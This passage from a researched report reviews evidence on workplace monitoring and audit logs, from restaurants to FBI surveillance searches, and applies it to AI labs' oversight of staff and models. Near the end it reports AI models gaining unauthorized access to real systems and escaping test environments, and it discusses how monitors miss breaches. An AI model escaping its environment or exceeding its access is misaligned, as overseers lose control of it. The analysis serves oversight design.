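Managers achieved this with few dismissals. Most were reluctant to fire servers, because training replacements was expensive and the reports implicated so many people. They tended to announce the software or let staff find out about it in conversation. Pierce and colleagues compared each server's theft before and after the software arrived. The drop was large enough to explain the whole improvement, so existing staff must have changed their behavior. Servers with a record of theft were more likely than others to leave, but seldom just after a report, which suggests that they left by choice. These findings fit Nagin's conclusion that the certainty of being caught matters more than the severity of the punishment.

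The reduction in theft grew from $7 a week in the first month to $48 in the third, although some restaurants had no data for the third month. Three months is too short to show whether servers would eventually notice that managers rarely fired anyone. The learning model predicts that some of the theft would return if they did.

### Call-center workers who didn't all respond

*Rational Cheaters vs. Intrinsic Motivators*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, describes an experiment that Nagin and three colleagues (2002) ran on 768 employees of an American telemarketing company. The employees phoned people to ask for donations to a nonprofit, and some reported pledges that nobody had made. The company could catch them by calling the supposed donors back.

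The researchers varied how closely the company seemed to be monitoring employees. A significant share of employees cheated more when detection seemed less likely, as Becker's model predicts, but a substantial share did not respond to the change. Whether employees responded was related to how they felt the company treated them in general.

An average effect can therefore hide differences between two groups. Suppose 30 of a lab's 100 engineers skip approvals when they think nobody will notice, and the other 70 never do. Logging approvals can improve the conduct of only the 30, but it applies to all 100. If some of the 70 take offence and stop reporting problems, the approval log won't show it.

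### Truck drivers who kept to their hours

The United States limits the hours truck drivers may work to prevent accidents caused by fatigue. Drivers used to record their hours in paper logbooks, which were easy to falsify. In December 2017, the government began requiring nearly all trucks to carry an electronic device that records driving time automatically and is hard to manipulate.

*Unintended responses to IT‐enabled monitoring* (Scott, Balthrop and Miller, 2021) examined how truck drivers responded to a federal mandate for monitoring devices. The data, as summarized in the University of Arkansas' *New research questions benefits of federally mandated truck monitoring devices*, covered four million roadside inspections and all federally recordable crashes between January 2017 and September 2018. The comparison group was eight large carriers that had installed the devices years earlier,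 so the mandate should have changed little for them.

Companies with a single truck had 43 percent fewer violations of the hours rules after the mandate. The true improvement may have been larger, because inspectors would have missed many violations that drivers hid in paper logbooks.

Enforcement seems to have added to the effect of the devices. An earlier version of the research, reported by Supply Chain Dive, found hours violations in 6 percent of inspections before the mandate, 3.8 percent while enforcement was light, and 2.5 percent once it became strict in April 2018. *Did the ELD Mandate Reduce Accidents?*, the researchers' article in the trade magazine MH&L News, reports a similar pattern for the most serious violations, which fell by roughly 36 percent at first and by more than 50 percent under strict enforcement. Some of the second drop could have come from carriers that put off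 installing the device until they had to, rather than from drivers becoming more afraid of penalties.

But single-truck companies also had 26 percent more violations for unsafe driving, such as speeding and following too closely. The likely reason is that many drivers earn more by covering more miles. A driver who used to cover 660 miles in 12 hours at 55 miles an hour must average 60 to cover the same distance in 11. The device would record a twelfth hour of driving, but it does not record unsafe lane changes.

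In 2015, the government estimated that the mandate would prevent 1,844 crashes and 26 deaths a year. Scott and colleagues found that crashes among small carriers did not fall and may have risen. This is plausible because unsafe driving is much more strongly linked to fatal crashes than fatigue is. But the data cover less than nine months after the mandate, and one-truck businesses differ from large carriers in many ways besides when they installed the device. According to FreightWaves' *Federal law designed to make trucking safer may have aggravated worst issues*, the US government can't confirm whether the mandate has improved safety.

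The truck study is a better warning for AI labs than the theory that effort moves to measured tasks, because drivers replaced one violation with another that was probably more dangerous. The device made it harder to work long hours, but drivers still had the same reasons to cover the distance. An AI lab could make the same mistake by strictly enforcing its required tests without changing the release date. Postponing the release when enforcement begins would remove much of the pressure.

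### Bankers who used their own phones

When bank staff's business communications went unrecorded, it was often because they had used a different device. US securities rules require brokers to keep their staff's business communications. In December 2021, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) began bringing cases against firms whose staff had discussed business by text message and on messaging apps, on personal phones that the firms didn't archive. By the end of September 2024, it had charged more than 100 firms and imposed more than $2 billion in penalties. The US derivatives regulator fined many of the same banks separately.

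JPMorgan's brokerage arm, the first large firm in the series, admitted that the practice was widespread. Those involved included managing directors and senior supervisors who were responsible for enforcing the rule. Junior staff would have had little reason to take the rule seriously if their managers were texting them about work.

These cases show that a firm can archive every message on its own systems and still miss much of what its staff say. They don't show how much misconduct moved to personal phones, because the fines were for missing records, regardless of what the messages said. Many bankers probably used personal phones because clients did or because texting was quicker, and would have done so even if the firm had archived nothing. Measuring how much archiving itself pushed staff onto personal phones would require comparing firms that archive with firms that don't, but the rule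 requires all of them to archive.

An archive doesn't contain messages sent outside it, so in the largest group of cases, in 2022, investigators measured the problem using messages that firms collected from the personal devices of a sample of staff. An AI company that archives its internal chat would need a similar check from outside the archive to estimate its coverage. Searching personal phones is highly intrusive, and a company might reasonably prefer to ask staff anonymously how much of their work they discuss elsewhere.

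### Factory workers who hid better methods

Monitoring can also stop people from breaking rules that should be broken. In *The Transparency Paradox*, Bernstein (2012) studied a factory in southern China that employed 14,000 people and could make up to two million mobile devices a week. Managers could see across the whole floor, and computers tracked output and defects on every line.

Three Chinese-born students took jobs on the assembly lines for a month without telling their coworkers that they were researchers. Experienced workers soon taught them faster ways of doing the job, and then taught them to stop using those methods whenever a manager came near. The student who used one shortcut for applying bar-code stickers estimated that it was at least four times as fast as the official method. Workers were supposed to wear gloves on both hands, but many wore only one glove or cut the fingertips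 off their gloves, and put on full pairs when a customer visited. On one line, the worker who kept the public tally of output wrote down 240 units an hour regardless of what the computer showed.

The factory paid a flat rate per shift, so workers gained no money from the shortcuts. Workers said they needed the shortcuts to meet their targets, and that explaining a better method to managers took more effort than hiding it. Because they hid the shortcuts, lines produced less while managers were watching. Managers saw people following the rules and learned very little about how the factory actually worked.

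Bernstein then planned an experiment with more transparency, but changed it after a worker said her line would be far more productive behind a curtain. He surrounded two randomly chosen production lines with curtains for five months. Each line had a day team and a night team, so the experiment compared 4 teams behind curtains with 28 others.

| Teams | Defect-free units per hour before | Defect-free units per hour after | Change |
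|---|---|---|---|
| Behind curtains (4) | 216.0 | 240.0 | +24.0 |
| In the open (28) | 219.1 | 218.2 | −0.9 |

The relative gain was about 25 units an hour, or 11.5 percent. It fell to about 15 units, or 7 percent, when Bernstein allowed for lasting differences between lines and looked at each hour separately. In a more cautious analysis, which used only one average per team before the curtains and one after, the gain was 21 units, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 2 to 40.

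Even this interval may be too narrow. The experiment had only two curtained lines, so a better line leader or a more reliable machine on one of them could have strongly affected the result. The workers might also have tried harder because the curtain made them feel special. Bernstein responds that output also rose on the night shift, where workers believed the curtain was there for the day shift. But teams swapped between days and nights about once a month, so the night workers also spent much of the experiment on the day shift.

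If the result is right, compliance probably fell when workers were behind the curtains, since they felt freer to depart from the official procedures. Output rose because the workers' own methods were often better than those procedures. A recording system that enforced the procedures perfectly would therefore have improved compliance but made the factory less productive.

With the curtains in place, computers still tracked each line's hourly output and defects, and engineers still came when a line stopped. The factory could therefore measure results while giving workers privacy in how they did the job. An AI lab could similarly log a few critical actions, such as exporting weights or launching a large training run, without recording engineers' screens all day.

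However, leaving all procedures to workers' judgment would be risky. The factory workers said their shortcuts caused no problems with quality or safety, and the count of defect-free units gives some support to the claim about quality. Nobody can check as quickly whether skipping a safety test on an AI model was harmless. An engineer who thinks a test is pointless may be right, and a lab would want to hear about it, but the factory's empty suggestion boxes suggest that the engineer might not report it.

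### Monitoring and the sense of responsibility

Some researchers think monitoring can make people break more rules. *Monitoring Employees Makes Them More Likely to Break Rules* (Thiel, Bonner and colleagues, 2022) describes a survey of more than 100 American employees. Monitored employees were substantially more likely to take unapproved breaks, ignore instructions, damage property and steal office equipment. The survey alone is very weak evidence that monitoring caused this behavior, because employers with badly behaved staff have more reason to monitor them.

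The researchers therefore ran an experiment with another 200 employees. They told half that they would be under electronic surveillance, then gave everyone an opportunity to cheat. Those who expected surveillance cheated more. They were also more likely to say that the person overseeing the surveillance was responsible for their behavior. The researchers think this explains the cheating, since people who feel that somebody else is in charge of their conduct may stop policing it themselves.

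Unlike the objection about distrust, Thiel's account allows that people may not resent monitoring, and may simply leave it to the person watching to judge right and wrong. An engineer might similarly assume that anything the system allows is acceptable, because security would otherwise have stepped in.

The experiment is probably better evidence of this psychological effect than of how recording works in a real job. The participants did a short series of tasks for someone they might never deal with again, so they had no career or reputation at stake. Thiel and colleagues accept that monitoring can deter specific violations, such as theft by restaurant workers, when detection leads to a prompt response. They also found that participants under surveillance cheated less if the administrator treated them respectfully and paid the promised reward. In the call-center experiment, workers' responses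 to monitoring were similarly related to how they felt their employer treated them.

### What the averages hide

*The impact of electronic monitoring on employees’ job satisfaction, stress, performance* (Siegel, König and Lazar, 2022) combined 70 independent samples of workers and experimental participants. It reports each result as a correlation, which runs from −1 to +1 and is zero when two things have no linear relationship.

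| Outcome | Samples | Correlation with monitoring | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job satisfaction | 16 | −0.10 | −0.16 to −0.04 |
| Stress | 34 | 0.11 | 0.05 to 0.17 |
| Performance | 32 | −0.01 | −0.06 to 0.03 |
| Counterproductive behavior | 11 | 0.09 | 0.02 to 0.16 |

Counterproductive behavior is the outcome closest to non-compliance. It covers conduct that breaks an organization's norms, from wasting time online to mistreating colleagues. Its correlation with monitoring, 0.09, is small. If half the workers in a large group were monitored, about 54 percent of the monitored workers would be above the group's median for such behavior, compared with 46 percent of the others.

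Nearly all the evidence on this outcome comes from studies outside the laboratory, which mostly compared existing groups or asked people about their own workplaces. They have the same weakness as Thiel's survey, because misconduct may lead employers to monitor. All of them also relied on reports by employees or their coworkers, and the people with the most to hide may be the least candid. The restaurant study used an objective measure, and the timing of its monitoring was nearly arbitrary, so it is better evidence of what monitoring causes, at least for one kind of theft.

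The results also differed widely between studies. Siegel and colleagues estimate that the true correlations between monitoring and counterproductive behavior average 0.09, with a standard deviation of 0.16, which implies a range from about −0.2 to 0.4 for most workplaces. In workplaces near the low end of that range, monitoring would be associated with noticeably less misconduct.

The finding on performance is limited evidence about compliance with a specific rule. The review excluded studies of hand washing because it is a single, well-defined behavior, while most jobs consist of many. Electronic monitoring sometimes worked well in those studies. Excluding them was sensible in a review of job performance, but getting approval before changing a training run, which an AI company may want its staff to do, is also a single, well-defined behavior.

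In hospitals, monitoring often did little good until staff saw their results. But in the review, monitoring with feedback had a correlation of 0.27 with stress and −0.31 with job satisfaction, compared with −0.02 and −0.10 for monitoring without feedback. Giving results to a whole team, as the New York hospital did, might avoid some of this stress, but the review didn't test that.

A larger meta-analysis by Ravid and colleagues (2023) also found no evidence that monitoring improves performance, and found that it increases stress. The study also reports that workers have more positive attitudes when employers are open about monitoring and make it less invasive.

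Neither review offers much evidence about AI developers. Half the studies that Siegel and colleagues used date from 2009 or earlier, and field research on monitoring has concentrated on call centers, where the work is highly standardized. Newer research is often about how monitoring feels to workers. For example, *Watched but Not Seen* (Jansen, Noorda and colleagues, 2025) compares electronic monitoring to imprisonment and examines whether it leaves workers feeling unrecognized. No field experiment seems to have measured rule-breaking by software developers with and without monitoring.

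### How these jobs compare with AI work

The workplaces differ in how clear their rules are and how easily a record reveals a breach. AI work includes tasks similar to those in each workplace.

| Workplace | Does the record reveal a breach? | How clear is the rule? | Similar case at an AI company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurants | Often, from a suspicious pattern of transactions | Very clear | A support specialist opens conversations unrelated to any customer's request |
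| Call centers | Yes, if someone contacts the donor | Very clear | An engineer reports a test that never took place |
| Trucks | Yes, almost automatically | Very clear, with a limit in hours | A training run starts without the required approval |
| Banks | No, if the message is on a personal phone | Mostly clear, though staff must judge what counts as business | A researcher discusses confidential methods outside company systems |
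| Factory | Usually only if someone sees it happen | Clear, but sometimes worse than the workaround | An engineer departs from a set procedure to finish an experiment |

Monitoring worked best in restaurants and trucks, where the rule was clear and a program could find likely breaches in data that staff couldn't easily avoid creating. Monitoring approvals and access to user data could work in much the same way. A lab would first have to link its logs to its approval and support systems, because it can only identify unapproved training runs by comparing the runs with a record of approvals.

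Much of the conduct that matters most for AI safety has no close equivalent in these studies. A lab may require researchers to investigate worrying test results "thoroughly", or to tell managers about any "significant" risk. Two competent people could disagree about whether someone had followed such a rule, even with a complete recording of the work. A lab would have to check the quality directly, for instance by having a second researcher examine a random sample of test results without seeing the first researcher's conclusions.

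## Audit logs and access checks in hospitals, police and intelligence agencies

A nurse who opens a neighbor's medical record is in a similar position to a support specialist who reads a customer's chatbot conversations. Both have lawful access to a sensitive database, and the access log rarely shows whether they had a good reason to use it. Hospitals and intelligence agencies have spent years trying to distinguish justified access from misuse, and their experience is the closest available evidence on AI operators.

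### From a log entry to a sanction

The DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation’s Querying Practices* (2025) gives a detailed public account of such checks on FBI searches of communications collected under Section 702, a US surveillance provision enacted in 2008. Section 702 lets agencies obtain the messages of foreigners abroad from American communications companies without a court order for each person. The collection also picks up messages from Americans in contact with those foreigners. FBI staff may search the collected messages, for example by name or phone number, only if specific facts make the search reasonably likely to find foreign intelligence. Between 1,500 and 2,500 employees ran searches in the year from April 2024.

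By the end of that year, a search about an American went through these steps:

1. The system records the search term, the date and the employee's identity.
2. Before the search runs, the employee writes down the facts that justify it and names the FBI official who approved it, usually a lawyer.
3. Auditors obtain the logs every week. They examine every search that the employee labeled as being about an American, and samples of the others.
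4. The auditors compare the search with the approval form. They check that the search terms match, that the approver had the authority to approve it, and that the facts support it.
5. If something looks wrong, the auditors usually email the employee, copying in a lawyer, to ask for an explanation or missing documents.
6. FBI lawyers investigate violations, and a senior official decides whether the employee was negligent. A first finding of negligence suspends the employee's access until they have retrained, and a third within two years can end it. Suspected deliberate or reckless misuse goes to the FBI's internal investigators.

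The written reason matters because auditors may ask about a search weeks or months later, when the employee no longer remembers it. One field office requires written reasons even for searches about foreigners, and its staff told the inspector general that they appreciated the protection.

Hospitals can automate part of the comparison, since a program can check whether an employee belongs to the team treating a patient. But an organization can keep a log that nobody reviews, or review the log and never tell employees what it found.

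### When the stated reason is one word

Police officers can search license-plate reader data with much less paperwork. The readers are roadside cameras that record passing cars, and many US departments share their data through a network run by Flock Safety. An officer who searches the network enters a reason, which is saved in the audit log.

In May 2025, the news outlet 404 Media reported that a Texas officer had searched cameras nationwide for a woman, giving as the reason that she had had an abortion. The sheriff said her family feared for her safety. That November, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, published an analysis of about 12 million logged searches obtained through public-records requests. The reasons were often only a few words long, and some officers had written just "protest".

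A reviewer can't judge a search from a reason like that. An officer investigating an assault at a protest might enter the same word as one tracking who attended. The logs were still useful because they let outsiders find searches worth questioning. But departments could have checked searches themselves by requiring a case number and comparing a sample of searches with the case files.

### Telling staff that someone noticed

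US health regulators call improper access to patient records by staff "a recurring issue", according to the medical news outlet The Hospitalist. Its article is about a hospital that faced a $240,000 cost after its security guards opened patients' records.

Jiang, Culbertson and Bai (2022), in *Effectiveness of Email Warning on Reducing Hospital Employees’ Unauthorized Access*, tested email warnings at a large academic medical center. Over seven months in 2018, a monitoring system flagged 444 employees for opening, without permission, the records of patients they weren't treating. The hospital emailed 219 of them on the night of the violation and did not contact the other 225. The email said that they had opened a record without a known work-related purpose and that unauthorized access was a privacy violation.

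| | Received an email | Received no email |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | 219 | 225 |
| Employees who did it again | 4 (2%) | 90 (40%) |
| Further violations | 4 | 326 |

The hospital logged and detected violations by both groups but told only one group. The trial therefore measures the effect of telling people what a review has found, and that effect was very large. The hospital disciplined nobody until the trial was over, so the email worked without actual punishment, though staff may well have expected it. The result is consistent with the hand-washing study in New York, where compliance was very low until staff could see their results.

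Some of the effect may have come from explaining the rule. In the group that received no email, 313 of the 326 further violations involved the same patient as the employee's first violation. These employees seem to have been following a particular person, perhaps a relative or colleague. The hospital forbids staff to open even a family member's record without written authorization, but some employees may not have known this or may have thought that looking was harmless. The email told recipients that they had broken a rule and that someone had noticed. An employee who already knew the rule and had a stronger motive might have responded less.

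The trial can't show whether monitoring prevents first violations, because the hospital had already caught everyone in it. An employee who receives a warning learns that the hospital can detect snooping, but colleagues learn this only if they hear about the warning. At the trial's rates, 444 employees who received no warning would commit about 1,088 violations, including their first ones. If all 444 received a warning, they would commit about 452, or 58 percent fewer, and nearly all of those would be first violations.

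It is also unclear how the hospital chose whom to email. The paper calls the trial nonrandomized but states that the hospital selected employees randomly, and the registry entry, MedPath's *The Effectiveness of Email Alerting on Reducing Employees' Unauthorized Access*, describes the trial as randomized. The paper doesn't compare the two groups' jobs or seniority. The trial's lead sponsor was Protenus, which sells software for monitoring access to patient records, and Protenus' *JAMA Open Network Article* identifies one of the researchers as the company's chief executive and co-founder. Modest differences between the groups are very unlikely to explain the gap between 2 and 40 percent, but an independent replication at another hospital would be valuable.

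### How the FBI reformed its searches

The Justice Department, which includes the FBI, audited Section 702 searches from the early years and at first found no significant problems. From about 2016, it found more and more improper searches. Many came from batch jobs, in which an employee runs many search terms under a single justification, so one bad decision could cause thousands of violations. In one case, staff searched for more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign.

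In 2018, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which oversees the program, found the FBI's search procedures inconsistent with the law and the Constitution. It noted that three other agencies required staff to write down why they were searching for an American, but the FBI didn't. In response, the FBI began asking staff for a reason in 2019, but let them pick one from a menu. The court later doubted that a menu choice showed why a particular search was justified. Asking for a reason was also only one of many changes the FBI made in that period.

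| 12 months to November | Estimated searches about Americans | Main changes during the period |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 852,894 | The FBI creates an internal audit office |
| 2021 | 2,964,643 | Searches exclude Section 702 data by default; lawyers approve large batches; staff write reasons in their own words |
| 2022 | 119,383 | Searches about politicians, journalists and other sensitive subjects need special approval; annual training |
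| 2023 | 57,094 | Escalating sanctions for negligence; reasons come before the search; lawyers approve all batches |
| 2024 | 5,518 | Every search about an American needs approval and receives an audit |
| 2025 | 7,413 | – |

The last figure comes from the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026), a staff report by a federal watchdog.

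The share of reviewed searches that failed the legal standard also fell, from about 9.4 percent in 2021 to 3.1 percent in 2022 and under 1 percent in the year from April 2024. In that last year, Justice Department auditors examined about 9,089 searches about Americans (a count that may include duplicates) and found that 127 broke some rule. Of these, 68 failed the legal standard. Staff had mistyped the search term in 37 and forgotten to apply an approved restriction in 13. In the other 18, they didn't have enough facts to justify the search. At most about 2 in 1,000 of the searches examined therefore reflected poor judgment about whether a search was justified.

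### Why the log can't take all the credit

The FBI already kept logs, and the Justice Department audited some searches, during the years when violations were at their worst, so logging and partial review were evidently not enough to prevent them.

It is hard to tell which of the later changes improved compliance, because the FBI introduced several within months of each other and across the whole organization, so no group had one change without the others. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General named several that it thought had helped, but didn't try to measure the effect of each. The FBI could have learned more by introducing each change in a few field offices at a time.

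The new default probably caused much of the drop in searches. Until 2021, the systems included Section 702 data in every search unless the user opted out, so staff often searched it without meaning to. After users had to opt in, the number of searches fell steeply over three months, and the court saw no other apparent explanation. The change prevented accidental searches, and it would have worked even on employees who didn't know their searches were logged.

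Preventing accidental searches can also lower the error rate without making anyone more careful. Suppose staff run 1,000 searches and 94 are improper, 60 of them by accident. If the system prevents those 60, 34 of the remaining 940 searches are improper, and the error rate falls from 9.4 to 3.6 percent.

Requiring a lawyer's approval for batches of searches probably helped too, because the lawyer could refuse an improper batch before it ran. Auditors found tens of thousands of improper searches from batch jobs between 2019 and 2021. After the FBI began requiring approval for every batch in September 2023, auditors found two batches that failed the legal standard. Staff also ran far fewer batches, down from 51 in the spring of 2022 to 5 in the spring of 2025.

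A single investigation into foreign cyberattacks accounted for most of the increase in searches in 2021, which makes the later drop look larger than it should. By 2022, searches had fallen 96 percent from their 2021 peak, but 86 percent from their 2020 level.

The timing also limits how much sanctions and full auditing can explain. Most of the fall in the error rate had happened by 2022, before the FBI introduced escalating sanctions and before auditors examined every search about an American. In the FBI's internal audits, the share of sampled searches that met the legal standard similarly rose from 82 percent (April 2020 to March 2021) to 96 percent (July 2021 to March 2022). Both samples also included searches of other surveillance data. The later measures may still have mattered, since the last few errors could be the hardest to remove.

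Requiring employees to write down a reason for a search may improve conduct by making them think about the rule first and by giving auditors something to check. The inspector general thought that written reasons had probably helped, but couldn't say how much. It also mattered when employees had to give the reason, because some found ways to see search results without giving one until the FBI required it before the search ran.

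It is clearer that the logs help find violations. In the year from April 2024, FBI field offices reported four improper searches about Americans, while auditors found 127. Staff may have seen little point in reporting mistakes that auditors would find anyway, so the comparison probably exaggerates how much self-reporting misses. But GAO (2026), a report by the agency that audits the government for Congress, found that the FBI relies on staff to report their own violations in another area, preliminary inquiries known as assessments. The FBI acknowledged that this probably undercounts them, but hadn't checked whether other tools could find the rest.

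### Searches that escaped the audit

Auditors examined every search that employees had labeled as being about an American. Employees therefore helped decide what the auditors saw, much as police officers do when they choose which encounters to record.

Auditors examined 10,667 searches that staff at 19 offices had labeled as being about foreigners and found that only 64 (0.6 percent) were about Americans. A single employee working from outdated guidance caused more than half of the mislabeled searches that auditors found in these reviews. But mislabeling can also hide misconduct. In an earlier case, an employee mislabeled a search to avoid having to write a reason for it.

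The FBI's main system also had a more serious gap. In August 2024, Justice Department lawyers learned of a filter that let staff select people who had been in contact with a surveillance target and read their communications. The lawyers concluded that using the filter counted as a search. But the system hadn't recorded each use, so nobody could audit past searches. It also hadn't prompted staff for a reason or an approval.

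The Justice Department thought most of these searches had probably met the legal standard, because each one narrowed an earlier search. Goitein (2026) points out in testimony to Congress that the number of such searches about Americans and the share that broke the rules are still unknown. The Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, calls the use of the filter a systemic violation of the 2024 law that required approvals and audits.

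The missing searches could greatly change the compliance figures. Most filter searches about Americans probably broke the procedural rules, since the system did not prompt staff for a reason or an approval. If staff ran just 1,000 of them in the year from April 2024, and all broke those rules, the share of searches about Americans that broke some rule would rise from 1.4 percent to about 11 percent. Examining every log entry would not have revealed the missing searches. The Justice Department's lawyers have no direct access to the system, but they sometimes watch FBI staff use it during visits and have periodically identified functions that led to violations.

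The FBI switched off the filter in early 2025 and later restored it in a form that logs each search and prompts the user for a reason. But problems with such tools seem to have continued. The American Prospect (2026), citing a newspaper report on government talking points, reports that a court later ordered agencies to rebuild their filter tools to follow the rules on searches about Americans.

Few details are public. EPIC, a privacy group, sued in November 2026 to obtain the court's March 2026 opinion, which EPIC says describes "major compliance problems". Section 702 lapsed in June 2026, but the government can keep operating under an existing court approval for up to a year after the court granted it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026).

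### Whether staff also avoided proper searches

Between 2023 and 2024, the number of searches about Americans fell by another 90 percent, even though the error rate was already low. Some of the searches that staff stopped running were probably unnecessary, but several FBI and Justice Department officials worried that staff were also avoiding searches that could have revealed a threat.

Witnesses suggested that searches declined because each one required a lot of paperwork, staff were tired of answering questions from two separate audit teams, and some feared punishment for an honest mistake. Employees called losing access "FISA jail", after the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. Many searches also return nothing, which makes the effort harder to justify. But the evidence for these explanations is mostly secondhand. None of the employees who ran searches told the inspector general that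 they were personally reluctant, and neither the FBI nor the Justice Department had analyzed the reasons for the decline.

If staff did fear punishment, they probably overestimated the risk. Between June 2023 and November 2024, the FBI decided more than 800 cases under its new accountability procedures and found negligence in six. It referred one employee for investigation of possible intentional or reckless misconduct. No one was found negligent twice.

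But a case could take months to resolve, and official descriptions of the penalties differ. *FISA Section 702 By The Numbers*, a government fact sheet, says the FBI immediately suspends access for anyone involved in an improper search, pending review. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General found that suspension wasn't automatic and that officials sometimes waived it for mistakes such as typing errors. An employee who expected to lose access over a typing error would have good reason to avoid a search that might find nothing.

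Searches rose again by about a third in 2025, according to an FBI letter described in Nextgov/FCW's *FBI queries of Americans’ data under FISA 702 rose 35% in 2025* (2026). The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board reports that searches about sensitive subjects, such as politicians, journalists and religious groups, rose much faster, from 227 in 2024 to 839 in 2025. These searches need special approval, which can take weeks or months, so heavier checks evidently don't always deter staff. The rise could also reflect a change in what the FBI was investigating.

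An AI company that audited all staff access to users' conversations could face the same difficulty. Staff might make fewer improper searches but also stop investigating suspicious accounts, because they would have to explain each investigation. To detect this, the company would need to track how many suspicious accounts staff investigated as well as how many violations auditors found.

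## What AI companies record and what the law requires

Government auditors have published detailed figures on how FBI staff search sensitive data, but no AI company seems to publish anything comparable about its own staff. Most of what outsiders know comes from the companies' safety policies, progress updates and announcements. These describe what a company plans and says it already does, but they don't show whether its staff follow the rules more closely as a result.

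### Anthropic's plan for "eyes on everything"

Anthropic has published one of the most ambitious recording plans. It aims to keep central records of all its critical AI development work and to have AI systems check them for security threats and concerning behavior by insiders, whether people or AI models. The company calls this an "eyes on everything" state and hopes to reach it by January 1, 2027.

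The plan would raise two of the three factors that determine the chance of catching a breach. Central records increase coverage, and AI systems can read far more of them than people could. The effect on recognition is harder to predict. An AI system could easily compare training runs with a list of approvals, but it might struggle to tell whether an engineer had a good reason to open a file of model weights. Coverage also depends on what Anthropic counts as critical. If small experiments don't count, for example, staff could break rules in them and the central records wouldn't show it.

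Anthropic thinks AI systems could fully automate the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027, and it expects to have met most of its safety goals by then. At that point, AI agents would produce much of the recorded activity. The records would need to show who instructed each agent so that reviewers could connect a breach to a person.

On October 19, 2026, Anthropic published updates on several of its goals but reported no result for this one, and its public list still showed none on November 24. The deadline hadn't passed by then, so the lack of a result isn't a sign of failure. An earlier copy of the roadmap shows that Anthropic had kept the same wording and target date since at least May.

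However, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, describes goals like this one as public targets rather than hard commitments. The company does expect to achieve them whatever its competitors do.

### Controls on access to model weights

Some of Anthropic's earlier plans were more specific. In October 2024, it published a non-binding list of security measures and said it already had many of them in place. Under the plan, employees would have to justify their need for access to model weights, respond to a prompt on a hardware security device and get approval. The access would be temporary and as narrow as possible. Security staff would monitor this access by hand and with automatic alerts, and would keep the main security logs in one place.

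This resembles the FBI's procedure for searches about Americans. The approver's power to refuse matters most for theft, because a company can't recall stolen model weights after a reviewer notices the theft.

The list also included decoys, such as fake model weights. Almost nobody has a work reason to open a fake, so even one access is worth investigating. But decoys can't show how often staff misuse the real weights, and they work less well against people who know which files are real.

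Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had reduced the number of human and software accounts with standing access to systems containing model weights or customer data. It had also blocked outbound traffic from its computing clusters by default and expanded its monitoring of activity on its machines.

These restrictions could reduce violations even if recording deterred nobody. If 100 people can open a file instead of 200, and each is equally likely to misuse it, expected misuse halves. A later fall in violations at Anthropic would therefore be as hard to attribute to recording as the fall at the FBI.

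Anthropic has considered watching staff more closely. Its *Previous goals*, an archive of targets it has met or changed, lists candidates for ambitious security projects in early 2026. One was a trial of continuous vetting for people in high-risk roles. Another was software that would learn how people normally use the company's systems and flag unusual activity. The company chose two other projects, one on isolated research environments and one on verifying model outputs. It had planned to start only one to three projects and may have pursued others separately, so the choice doesn't show that it rejected the ideas about staff.

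### Records that nobody read in time

In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had internet access because of a mistake in another organization's test environment. The incidents show how Anthropic reviewed its records, but they can't show how recording affects people, because it was AI models that gained the unauthorized access.

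Anthropic monitored some high-risk tests as they ran. For the rest, it generally ran automated reviews afterwards on only a sample of the transcripts. It began the investigation that found the three incidents after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had escaped a test environment. In a follow-up letter, the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, put the number of test runs in Anthropic's review at 141,006 and asked whether the company could now say there had been no other incidents. Reading more of the transcripts might have revealed the incidents sooner, but more recording wouldn't have, because the transcripts already existed.

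Anthropic's automated monitors look for flaws in training environments, the simulated tasks on which models practice. Human reviewers wrongly dismissed some of the monitors' warnings as false alarms, so flawed environments stayed in use longer than they should have. By spring 2026, the company was also building new environments faster than its systems could vet them.

The "eyes on everything" plan could have the same problem. If AI systems flag more conduct than the security team can investigate, the team may start dismissing flags too readily. The review rate would then look excellent while real breaches went unpunished. Anthropic could check for this by giving a random sample of dismissed flags to a second reviewer who doesn't know the first reviewer's decision.

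According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, a few contractors used Anthropic's models outside their assigned work through an access path that stayed open for several weeks, and the company learned of it from an outside tip.

### When a review finds nothing

If a company reviews its records and finds no violations, its staff may have behaved well, or its reviewers may be unable to recognize a violation. Anthropic faced a version of this problem when it checked whether its training data matched Claude's Constitution, the published principles for its Claude models. It had planned to look for egregious conflicts with the Constitution that Claude itself could detect in a representative sample of the data and rewards from the later stages of training.

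The check found nothing beyond what Anthropic's existing reviews were catching, so the company stopped running it routinely. A later run on a sample of training data again flagged nothing.

How much an empty result shows depends on the reviewer. Suppose that a share v of all items break a rule, and that the reviewer recognizes each bad item with probability r. If the reviewer examines n items chosen at random, the chance of finding nothing is

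(1 − v × r)ⁿ

This chance falls below 5 percent once v exceeds about 3 / (n × r). A review that finds no violations is good evidence that v is below this limit, but only if the company knows r. The table shows the limit for a review of 1,000 items.

| Share of bad items the reviewer recognizes (r) | Highest share of bad items consistent with an empty result |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.3% |
| 30% | 1% |
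| 10% | 3% |
| 1% | 30% |
| 0% | No limit |

A company can estimate r by planting violations and counting how many the reviewer finds. If the reviewer catches 90 of 100 planted violations, r is about 0.9, and finding no violations in 1,000 real items becomes reassuring. The planted violations have to resemble real ones, which is difficult when nobody knows what a clever insider would do. Anthropic has tested its safety assessments in a similar way, by applying them to models it deliberately trained to misbehave, although it did less of this than it had intended.

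Reviewing a random sample is much better for measuring common carelessness than for finding a single act of sabotage. If an insider tampers with one item in 100,000, a sample of 1,000 has a 1 percent chance of including it, so even a perfect reviewer would probably miss it.

Anthropic's decision to stop the check was reasonable if its other reviews do the same job. Anthropic's wording suggests that those reviews were catching some problems, so it wasn't relying only on the check having found nothing. But two reviews can agree because they miss the same problems, which is more likely if both rely on similar AI models. And if staff know that a check has stopped, it can no longer deter them.

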